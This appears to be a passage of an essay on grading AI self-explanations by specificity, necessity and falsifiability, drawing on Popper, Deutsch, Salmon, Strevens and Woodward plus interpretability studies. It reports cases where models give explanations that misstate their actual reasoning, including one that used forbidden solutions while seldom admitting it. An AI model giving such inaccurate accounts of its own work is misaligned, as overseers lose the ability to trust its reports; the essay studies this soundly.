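# Grading AI explanations by specificity and necessity rather than plausibility

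## Plausible, faithful and good explanations

Most AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language run on a large language model, a computer program that is trained on a very large body of human writing and produces text piece by piece. When asked why it gave an answer, a model almost always supplies a reason, and the reason usually reads well. It may still be false, either because it gets the subject matter wrong or because, though reasonable, it isn't what led the model to its answer. Philosophers of science have long studied how good explanations differ from ones that merely sound good, and some of their criteria look usable for grading a model's explanations: an explanation should fit the particular case and not every case, it should have no unnecessary parts, and some possible observation should be able to refute it. Whether these criteria work for this purpose depends first on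 what exactly is being graded.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model gets 95 and, if asked how, gives the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, add the tens. Researchers at the company traced the computation inside the model and arrived at a different account, in which two routes run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the total, the other determines its last digit, and the results combine into 95. Both accounts are clear and reach the right number, but a reader who had only the two descriptions would probably prefer the model's because it is more familiar.

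But the accounts make different predictions. In the school method, the tens depend on the ones because of the carried 1, so interfering with the ones should also upset the tens. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for the last digit of either number, the last-digit route failed but the estimate of the total's size stayed mostly intact. This result fits parallel routes but not carrying, although by Anthropic's own account the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) calls the tracing results suggestive, not definitive. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation differs from its computation because it learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums internally without any such guide.

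The carrying story is a self-explanation, an explanation that a model gives of its own answer, before or after giving it. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The model draws on this text as it works, which often improves the answer, and people read the same text as a report of how the model got there. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers built around chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

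Suppressing the last-digit signals was an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or corrupt a part and see what changes. A counterfactual is a version of the input or the reasoning that differs in one chosen respect. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small open model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to consult the solutions. Their counterfactual version replaced the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the relevant solution, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using it differed by only 1.6 points. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers ask to score a model's output.

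### What an explanation can be true of

The carrying story is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but not of what went on inside Claude. So before asking whether an explanation is true, we need to ask what it explains. There are three candidates.

An explanation of the world says why the answer is right, and its truth depends on the subject matter, not on the inner workings of whatever produced it. Even for these explanations, fluency and success are poor guides to truth. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models work on two engineering tasks, compiler optimization (making programs run better by changing how software translates them for the machine) and tuning the settings of a learning system. An explanation counted as grounded if the mechanism it stated matched the changes that instruments could measure. Where the causes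 were hard to observe, the models' actions tended to succeed while their explanations of why they succeeded were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. Where the causes were easy to observe, the models tended to diagnose the problem correctly but act ineffectively, a gap of 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were coherent in both settings. With only two tasks and a confidence interval of 33 to 91 on the combined 61-point swing, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its existence is enough to show that coherence and success don't establish that an explanation is true. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true.

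A model's explanation of its own decision is about what happened in the model. It is true if it reports what led to the answer, even if the answer is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general terms, and an example from Barez and colleagues illustrates it. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30, but the question includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the hint and answers 32. The explanation "I took the total from the question" would be true, even though the answer is wrong. A careful derivation ending in 32 would be a false explanation, because the model didn't reach its answer that way.

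A researcher's explanation of a model, such as the account of the two parallel routes, concerns the same events as a self-explanation but is based on measurements and interventions. It is true only if the parts it names exist in the model and do what it says they do. Showing that a part exists is much easier than showing what it does. Dalton trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a chosen quantity off a model's internal activity, and found that they could recover the carries in addition problems from Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Dalton then tried altering that information to see whether the answer changed as arithmetic requires. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, one method of swapping the carry produced the predicted answer at most 12.5% of the time, and another never did. Dalton allows that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places. The probe results show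 that information about the carry is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is correct and it accurately describes the model's decision process. This definition is unhelpful because it labels both an accurate report of bad reasoning and a fabricated report of good reasoning as unfaithful. It is reasonable to want both properties from a medical or legal system, but the word "faithful" is better kept for accuracy about the model.

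### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the terms in that narrower sense in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is the usual source for the distinction, though they did not invent the terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous for researchers to conflate them. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, worse than no explanation. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility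 does not depend on whether the model was right or whether the explanation is faithful.

The most common scoring methods reward plausibility. When people rate explanations by preference, for example, they see the question, the answer and the explanation, but not what happened inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, since a reader can sometimes catch an explanation contradicting itself or infer that something is missing. But an explanation without visible faults tells the reader very little about the model, and fluent models write many such explanations.

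The same limitation affects reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train language models. In the math-book experiment, Ferreira and colleagues found that a reward model gave high scores to correct answers whose explanations did not mention the forbidden solutions, and lower scores to those whose explanations included an admission of using them. The lower scores are reasonable, because an admission is visible evidence that the language model disobeyed the instruction not to use the solutions. But a reward model that receives only the text cannot tell whether a language model that doesn't mention the solutions ignored them or used them without saying so.

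Reference-matching scores measure how closely a model's explanation resembles explanations written by people, so they can penalize an accurate account of what the model did. For 36 + 59, the reference would almost certainly describe carrying the 1. Claude's self-explanation would get close to full marks, and an accurate description of the two parallel routes would do badly. The problem is worse when the model is wrong, since the reference then justifies an answer that the model did not give. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human-provided labels from tests of faithfulness. A single reference is a crude measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people explain the same decision in different ways, and that a doctor may reject a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing.

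Experiments with readers support the worry, with some qualifications. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while those who also saw an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer accepted 66.0%. The group with explanations was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with 58.3% accuracy against 53.8%, though with 25 people in each group this is weak evidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Using an LLM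 judge instead does not obviously help, because in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted both human and model ratings of how plausible it was.

There is some evidence that more convincing explanations are also more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to score explanations on qualities such as clarity, with human-written explanations as references, and found that the scores correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness based on interventions inside the models. The sample of models was small, a limitation noted in the paper. More importantly, the comparison was between models. Stronger models may well write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful on average, but this would not show whether the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful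 one.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists usefulness, which it calls utility, alongside the other two qualities. Usefulness can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what influenced the model.

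An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree, which grading requires.

### Necessary to the explanation, necessary to the answer

One way to grade an explanation is to ask whether each part of it is needed. The physicist David Deutsch has a well-known version of this idea, that good explanations are hard to vary. But "needed" has two meanings here, and they require different tests. A component is necessary to the explanation if the account no longer explains the outcome without it, which one can check by examining the argument. A component is necessary to the answer if the model answers differently once someone removes or alters it, and checking this requires an experiment on the model.

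The triangle shows how they come apart. To explain why the perimeter is 30, the derivation needs the line that gives the third side as 13. Delete the line and there is a hole in the argument. Barez and colleagues describe an error from earlier research in which a model writes 16 for a third side that should be 13, and then, some lines later, adds 13 as though it had written that all along. With 16, the perimeter of our triangle would be 33. So the line is necessary to the explanation, and yet the model reaches the right answer with the line in ruins. The written line was not necessary to the answer. (The number 13 may have been. The model presumably got it from somewhere, just not from the page.)

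Something can also be necessary to a model's answer but irrelevant to why the answer is correct. In the math-book experiment, the solution in the prompt often made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so it was necessary in those cases, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of why the algebra comes out as it does.

Barez and colleagues overlook this distinction. They propose that if an assertion in a chain of thought can be replaced with its opposite without changing the answer, it is irrelevant and does not belong there. This is a sensible test of what influenced the model's answer, but it gives the wrong result as a test of the argument. The perimeter still depends on the length of the third side, even if a particular model could answer without reading it.

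Once a model's answer has settled, a later step in its chain of thought may be indispensable to the written proof but make no difference to the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence, had the model answer immediately, and recorded the point at which the answer settled. The change usually happened at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the text, but 13–23% of the way through for one model and 43–68% for another. They then corrupted numbers in solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the settling point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it.

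These figures need caution because Scalena and colleagues measured what a model would answer if interrupted, and they left out problems that it could solve with no written reasoning. The later text also had some effect on the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when half of the numbers in that text were altered. Dalton's carries show that a model has not necessarily settled on an answer just because a probe can read the answer from its internal activity. Interventions provide stronger evidence of early decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use an external tool before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the internal activity in the opposite direction, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new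 decision.

The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what probes could read inside a model with what another language model could infer from the chain of thought so far. On questions that mostly call for recall, probes could read the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning improved at nearly the same rate. On those questions, at least, the model seems to have needed much of the reasoning it wrote.

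## Specificity, necessity and falsifiability in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have mostly discussed falsifiability, necessity and specificity to address problems such as how to tell science from pseudoscience or what is wrong with a myth, rather than whether a speaker has accurately reported its own reasoning. A criterion that works well for theories of the seasons may not work for self-explanations, so it matters which bad explanations each criterion rules out and which it allows.

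### What an explanation rules out

Popper (1957), in *Science*, traces the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919, when his friends admired the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler for seeming to explain practically everything. Popper came to think that this was a flaw. A follower of Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who gives his life trying to save the child felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freudians could explain both men just as easily. Since the theories fitted whatever the men did, nothing the men did could be evidence for them.

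Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun's edge should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington observed this shift in 1919. If there had been no shift, as people before Einstein would have expected, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain outcomes, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

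Popper compared how falsifiable statements are by comparing the sets of observations that would contradict them. "All planets have circular orbits" rules out everything that "all planets have elliptical orbits" rules out, because a circle is a kind of ellipse, and it also rules out elongated ellipses. The claim about circles is therefore more falsifiable and has more content, although it is false. This comparison works only if one set contains the other. "All planets have circular orbits" and "all heavenly bodies have elliptical orbits" each rule out something the other allows, so we can't rank them by logic alone. Popper thought that any single numerical scale for all statements would have to contain something arbitrary, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to score explanations out of ten.

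The explanation "I weighed all the relevant considerations" has the same weakness as Adler's theory, since a model could give it for any decision. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is much better in this respect because it implied a prediction that Anthropic's researchers could test, and their results contradicted it.

It seems possible to refute an explanation of a single decision. If a model's explanation is that it rejected a loan applicant because of a low income, then a higher income should usually make a difference, and anyone with access to the model can change the income and run it again. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, sets refutability aside for such explanations because each concerns one outcome of one model, so no further instance could refute it. On this view, refutability would only test the method that generates explanations. But Zukerman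 also accepts that an explanation of a decision should handle counterfactual questions, and an explanation can be refuted if its answer to such a question can be checked.

### Hard to vary

Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, agrees that scientific theories should be testable but denies that testability is what makes them good. His main example is the Greek myth about winter. Hades kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter negotiates her release, but under the contract Persephone eats a magic seed that compels her to return to Hades once a year. While she is away, Demeter is sad and makes the world cold. The myth is testable. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, so a Greek who visited Australia during the Greek winter could have refuted it.

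Deutsch thinks nobody should have needed the trip, because the details of the myth have so little to do with the seasons. Suppose Persephone escaped instead of being released, and every spring she takes revenge by filling the underworld with cold air, which pushes hot air up into our world and causes summer. This story makes the same predictions as the original, though it is close to its opposite. In the Norse version, the seasons follow the fortunes of the god Freyr in his war against the cold. Every detail in these stories could be replaced except the claim that gods cause the seasons.

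Testing doesn't help much with an explanation like this. If the Greeks had learned that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, they could have added that Demeter drives the warmth away from where she is, to the south. The revised myth would have fit the new facts without being any closer to the truth. A prophet who picks another date after the world fails to end makes the same kind of revision.

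The real explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and receives more heat per unit of area. Deutsch calls this kind of explanation hard to vary, because every detail is needed to account for the seasons. The moon couldn't replace the sun, for example, because the moon's position in the sky doesn't repeat once a year. We can also check parts of the explanation without observing the seasons, such as whether a surface facing a source of heat warms more than one tilted away from it. And if the two hemispheres had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory.

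In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) separates two kinds of variation in this argument. One can change an explanation's details without changing its predictions, as with Persephone's escape, or change the explanation to fit new data, as with the southern warmth. Elton also points out that enough additions and subtractions can turn any explanation into any other, so "hard to vary" has no definite meaning until someone decides which changes to allow. Anyone trying to turn the idea into a formula has to make that decision first.

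A very simple explanation can still be very easy to vary, and Deutsch gives "Demeter did it" as an example. In the forum discussion *David Deutsch*, one commenter read "hard to vary" as "free of unnecessary detail" and added that this would be nothing new. Another correctly replied that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary detail and is still a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard.

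In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Applying these criteria requires knowing the facts and the rival explanations as well as the text, so the same explanation can be good in one century and bad in the next. Deutsch also holds that an experiment by itself can at most create a problem for an explanation. The explanation is refuted only once a good rival accounts for the same facts and the new result. In the case of 36 + 59, the account with two parallel routes was such a rival.

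A false theory can be hard to vary. Deutsch says that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, and physics has an example in Newton's theory of gravity, which is tightly built but has been replaced by general relativity. A passage in the forum post *The worldview of David Deutsch*, apparently quoted from him, argues that even if we expect all our best theories to fail eventually, and therefore believe their negations, the false theories still contain our deepest knowledge of physics. The negation of Newton's theory, for example, is true but doesn't explain anything.

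This is a sensible thing to say about Newton, though partly for a reason that has little to do with tightness. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, observes that Newton's theory is badly wrong about what exists (there is no gravitational force in general relativity) but approximately right about how the motion of bodies depends on their masses and distances when gravity is weak and speeds are low. A false self-explanation might have no such merit. A well-constructed account of why a model turned down someone's loan doesn't help them if it gets the dependence on income wrong.

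The carrying story is hard to vary as an explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but easy to vary as an explanation of how Claude got 95. Leaving out the carried 1 changes the total to 85. But Claude might have added 60 and subtracted 1, counted up from 59, or remembered the sum, and each of these methods also gives 95. Changing a detail makes the carrying story fail because of the rules of arithmetic, which are the same whichever method Claude used. Someone who gives the story a high mark for this has therefore learned nothing about how Claude got the answer.

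### Parts an explanation can do without

Modern discussion of irrelevant parts starts with Carl Hempel. In the model he and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, explaining an event means deducing a description of it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes Hempel's version as the most detailed and influential statement of this idea. The problem is that such a deduction can include irrelevant premises. In one example, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on a sample of table salt. All salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water, so this sample does too. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the spell is irrelevant because all salt dissolves in water. In another well-known example, John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant,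 so Jones doesn't, but the pills are irrelevant because he couldn't have become pregnant anyway.

Wesley Salmon's reply was to ask for relevance in place of deduction. In the account that Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, develops, a factor C helps to explain an outcome E within a class A only if it changes the probability of E there:

P(E | A and C) ≠ P(E | A)

A man's probability of not becoming pregnant is 1 with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant to the explanation. They are relevant for women who might otherwise conceive, because they change the probability. Among people in general, taking the pills might well go along with a different chance of pregnancy, so one has to divide people by sex before asking whether the pills are relevant. Salmon therefore wanted the classes divided until no relevant factor could divide them further.

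Requiring this sort of relevance rules out the spell but still lets symptoms count as explanations. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it. Salmon's partial answer was that once we know the air pressure, the barometer reading no longer changes the probability of a storm. The pressure "screens off" the barometer. But this works only if we have thought of the pressure, and Salmon came to believe that statistics weren't enough and that an explanation has to describe the causal process.

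In 1965, J. L. Mackie analyzed causes using the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but without the short circuit the others would not have been enough. The whole set wasn't necessary, because an overturned lamp could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. This definition describes most of what people ordinarily call causes, and it makes "necessary" relative to a particular set of conditions.

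*Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) addresses cases in which asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause gives the wrong answer. For example, two children throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it a moment later. The first throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Strevens's remedy is to remove the cause from an argument instead of imagining that it never happened. Premises about the first throw, the stone's path and the fragile glass together entail that the bottle breaks. If the premise about the throw is removed, the rest no longer entail this.

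One could write a similar argument about the second throw. To exclude it, Strevens requires the steps of the argument to follow the actual causal process, which he calls causal entailment. The second stone never hit the bottle, so an argument that includes its impact as a step doesn't meet this requirement.

In a later book, *Depth*, Strevens turned this into a general procedure. One starts with true premises that causally entail the event, deletes every premise the derivation doesn't need, and makes the rest as vague as possible while the event still follows. One example is the death of Rasputin. Mars exerted a gravitational pull on him as he died, but his death follows without that premise, so one deletes it. Similarly, in explaining why a stone broke a bottle, "heavy enough" would replace the stone's exact mass.

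The deletion procedure gives the most exact account we have of what it means to be necessary to an explanation, as distinct from being necessary to the outcome. The first throw is necessary to the explanation of the broken bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. A test that removed the throw from the world would therefore show no effect, and experiments that remove steps from a model's reasoning have the same problem.

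But there are two problems with using the procedure as a grade. Suppose an explanation contains two reasons, each sufficient without the other. The grader can delete either one but not both, so the list of unnecessary parts depends on which one the grader deletes first. The more serious problem is that a grader can't tell from the text alone whether an entailment is causal. Hall, in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, raises problems for causal entailment and proposes a different approach to it. Even if those problems can be fixed, a grader has to know which derivation follows the real causal process, and people usually read a model's self-explanation to find that out. The grader can check from the text whether the steps are needed for the conclusion to follow, but a model's invented derivation can pass that check just as a true one can.

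### Dials and switches

Strevens's procedure removes detail but keeps any detail on which the outcome depends, so it is largely compatible with specificity. How much detail an explanation needs depends on how finely we describe what it is supposed to explain. The stone's mass hardly matters if we want to know why the bottle broke, but it matters a good deal if we want to know why it broke into these particular pieces.

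James Woodward's account of causal specificity fits well with grading explanations by specificity. A radio's on-off switch and tuning dial are both causes of what we hear. The switch has two positions and determines only whether there is any sound, while the dial has many positions that bring in different stations. Woodward calls a cause specific in this sense when many of its values map onto many different values of the effect, ideally one to one, so that someone who controls the cause has fine control over the effect.

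In 2015 Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed to measure this with mutual information, a quantity from information theory. If C is the cause and E is the effect, then

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

where H(E) is our uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | C) is what remains of that uncertainty, on average, once we know the value of C. The important condition is that someone sets C by intervention. If we merely observed C, a barometer would score well as a cause of storms.

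Suppose a radio dial has eight positions, each of which brings in a different station, and we choose a position at random. We have three bits of uncertainty about what we will hear and none once we know the position, so the dial scores 3 bits. An on-off switch, set to either position with equal probability, scores 1 bit. A badly made knob with eight positions, seven of which play the same station and one of which turns the radio off, scores only about 0.54 bits when set at random. This is less than the switch scores, because moving between most of the knob's positions changes nothing.

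These numbers assume that we choose all dial positions equally often. If the radio's owner almost never touches the dial, it accounts for little of the variation in what we hear, and a measure based on actual use would be close to zero. Griffiths and colleagues showed that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined until we choose a probability for each of its values. This dependence reflects a real difference between what a cause could do and what it usually does, and a grader has to say which one is of interest.

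Causal specificity is a property of the factor an explanation names, while an explanation's own specificity is how well it fits this case and not others, but the two are connected. "The model answered 32 because it received a question" names a real and necessary cause, but receiving a question is like the on-off switch and would explain any answer. "The model answered 32 because the question contained a false total of 32" names something more like a dial, at least if a false total of 34 would have produced the answer 34. Popper's complaint about Adler is similar. Feelings of inferiority were supposed to cause both the drowning and the rescue, so they couldn't explain why a man did one and not the other.

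A more specific explanation isn't always better, though. If a radio is silent because somebody switched it off, a detailed account of the dial would be a bad explanation.

### Are good explanations more likely to be true?

Specific explanations tend to have a price. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

so adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. Popper accepted this consequence. A theory that forbids more is less probable for that very reason, and Popper thought so much the worse for probability as the aim of science.

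Readers often judge a more specific account to be more probable, although adding detail can never raise its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and published a series of experiments on it in 1983. In the most famous one, people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of 142 students chose the second. In another experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would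 break off relations, and their typical estimate was 0.47%. The second event was less probable, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break, and forecasters rated it about three times as probable.

This should worry anyone who wants to grade explanations by their detail. Woodward gives the example of aspirin. For a long time there was strong evidence that aspirin relieves pain, but none about how. The claim that it relieves pain by a particular mechanism would explain more if it were true, but the evidence didn't support it, and it must be less probable than the claim that aspirin relieves pain. Similarly, if we always believed the most detailed explanation, then when a randomized trial showed that a drug works, we would have to believe some elaborate speculation about its chemistry.

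A detailed explanation can still be more probable than a vague one, because the inequality compares a claim with the same claim plus something else, and rival explanations are rarely related in this way. Suppose an experiment has eight possible results. A vague theory makes all eight equally likely on every run, and eight sharp theories each predict a different result every time. The vague theory starts with a probability of 1/2 and each sharp theory with 1/16. After one run, only one sharp theory survives. Multiplying each theory's starting probability by the probability it gave the result yields 1/16 × 1 = 1/16 for the sharp theory and 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 for the vague one, so the two are now equally probable. If a second run gives the same result, the sharp theory becomes eight times as probable as the vague one.

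So fitting the result that we already had merely paid for the extra detail, and it took a new result to put the sharp theory ahead. I think this is the best case for rewarding specificity, but it is a case for specific explanations that pass further tests. A model's explanation of an answer that it has already given is in the position of the sharp theory after one run, at best. (Deutsch would reject the calculation altogether, because his account of science has no place for the probability of a theory.)

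Lipton distinguishes the loveliest explanation, which would give us the deepest understanding if it were true, from the likeliest, which is most likely to be true. He thought loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Part of the evidence is that scientists favour theories that are precise, simple and broad, that describe a mechanism and that fit what we already know, and these qualities plausibly also make an explanation satisfying. Darwin argued similarly that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts as satisfactorily as natural selection does.

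Woodward doesn't believe that there is any such general connection. It would be very useful to be able to predict diabetes or schizophrenia from a handful of genes, but that is no reason to think that we can. Why should it be any different with explanations? That a hypothesis would explain a lot if it were true is a reason to investigate it. To find out whether it is true, scientists need evidence that eliminates its rivals, and Woodward calls this inference to the only explanation. On this reading, Darwin's argument works because facts such as functionless traits count against separate creation, and loveliness doesn't come into it. Woodward also cites a formula from the philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober. If O is an observation, H is a hypothesis and EXPL is the fact that H would explain O if both were true, then

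P(H | O and EXPL) = P(H | O)

This is another case of Salmon's screening off. They argue that once we have taken the observation into account, the fact that H would explain it adds no further support for H.

Elliott, in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, takes a position between the two. Some creationists hold that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and that we can see distant stars because light used to travel faster. According to Elliott, this hypothesis would, if true, explain the starlight just as well as the standard account does. It is a terrible hypothesis because it is implausible given everything else we know. Elliott concludes that plausibility, simplicity and the other familiar virtues don't measure how well a theory would explain, though they may still be good guides to the truth.

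Elliott's position seems to me the most useful for grading, because it requires us to consider each virtue separately. Some virtues are plainly connected with truth. An explanation that contradicts itself is false, and one that contradicts well-established facts probably is. Following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Zukerman classes consistency as an epistemic virtue but simplicity and unification as pragmatic ones, which are reasons to prefer a theory regardless of whether it is true. The status of simplicity is more controversial than this suggests, but there is no generally accepted argument that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

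Woodward's alternative has its own weakness, because elimination works only if the true explanation is among the candidates. Woodward replies that scientists can often exclude whole classes of rivals at once, as a randomized experiment does with hidden common causes. That reply is fair for drug trials but less reassuring for language models, because we usually can't list the ways a model might have reached an answer, and a self-explanation typically comes with no rivals.

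If lovely theories in mature sciences do tend to be true, one reason may be that scientists' sense of what is lovely has changed over centuries of seeing attractive theories fail. A model, by contrast, learns what a good explanation looks like from human writing and human approval, and people have had little chance to correct either against facts about the inside of a model.

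## Turning the criteria into formulas

A grader who wants to mark explanations for being hard to vary, or for having no unnecessary parts, has to know what to calculate. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose definitions for these and about a dozen other qualities. They wrote for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which computations happen inside neural networks, including language models. They were motivated by a case in which two research groups published contradictory explanations of how the same model does the same task. Both explanations looked valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

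The resulting Explanatory Virtues Framework first requires an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would probably fail, since Anthropic's researchers found two parallel routes instead of carrying. The formulas then rank the explanations that pass. They are less useful for self-explanations than they look, because most of the effort goes into finding out whether a self-explanation passes.

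Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. Woodward denies that explanatory loveliness does this in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly leave it to the philosopher Samuel Schindler to defend the claim that explanatory virtues indicate truth, and concentrate on defining the virtues precisely.

### Accuracy, precision and complexity

The accuracy of an explanation E is the probability it gives to the data already in hand, which they write as x_T:

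Acc(E) = P(x_T | E)

These probabilities are often tiny, so it is easier to take base-2 logarithms and count in bits. A log accuracy of −20 means the explanation gave the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A score this low doesn't by itself mean the explanation is bad. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has the same probability, and no explanation could honestly have given it a higher one in advance.

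Precision is the log probability we should expect an explanation to assign to the data if the explanation is true. In the earlier experiment with eight possible results, a theory that makes all eight equally likely has a precision of −3 bits, and a theory that predicts one result with certainty has a precision of 0, the maximum. If the predicted result doesn't occur, the second theory's accuracy falls to zero but its precision doesn't change. Precision is the framework's closest equivalent to specificity, and like specificity, it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true.

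Popper thought that any single scale for how much theories rule out would be partly arbitrary. Precision avoids this only by requiring every explanation to assign a probability to every possible result, which few explanations in ordinary language do. A grader would have to supply the probabilities for "I rejected the application because of the low income", and two graders might well supply different ones.

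Two explanations can also fit each fact equally well but differ in how well they fit the facts together. Suppose two coins both land heads. They may be ordinary coins, or somebody may have glued them side by side with both heads facing the same way. Both explanations give each coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the first gives the pair a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/2. That doubling is a gain of one bit, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation. Conspiracy theories lack simplicity, but, as the two authors note, they have a lot of this virtue because a hidden plot connects everything with everything else.

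They give three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its description length in bits given what we already know, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Counting entities is the crudest, because an intricate object and a trivial one both count as one. They don't settle on a measure and list finding the right one as an open problem for the field.

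### Hard to vary, in bits

Their formula for Deutsch's criterion combines accuracy with a complexity measure k:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, meaning that no small edit increases hv. An edit inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps symbols.

Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −20 and takes 30 bits to state, and consider three ways of editing it.

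| Version | Log accuracy | Length in bits | hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −20 | 30 | −50 |
| Add an 8-bit clause that improves the fit a little | −17 | 38 | −55 |
| Cut a 6-bit clause that the explanation needs | −32 | 24 | −56 |
| Cut a 6-bit clause that does nothing | −20 | 24 | −44 |

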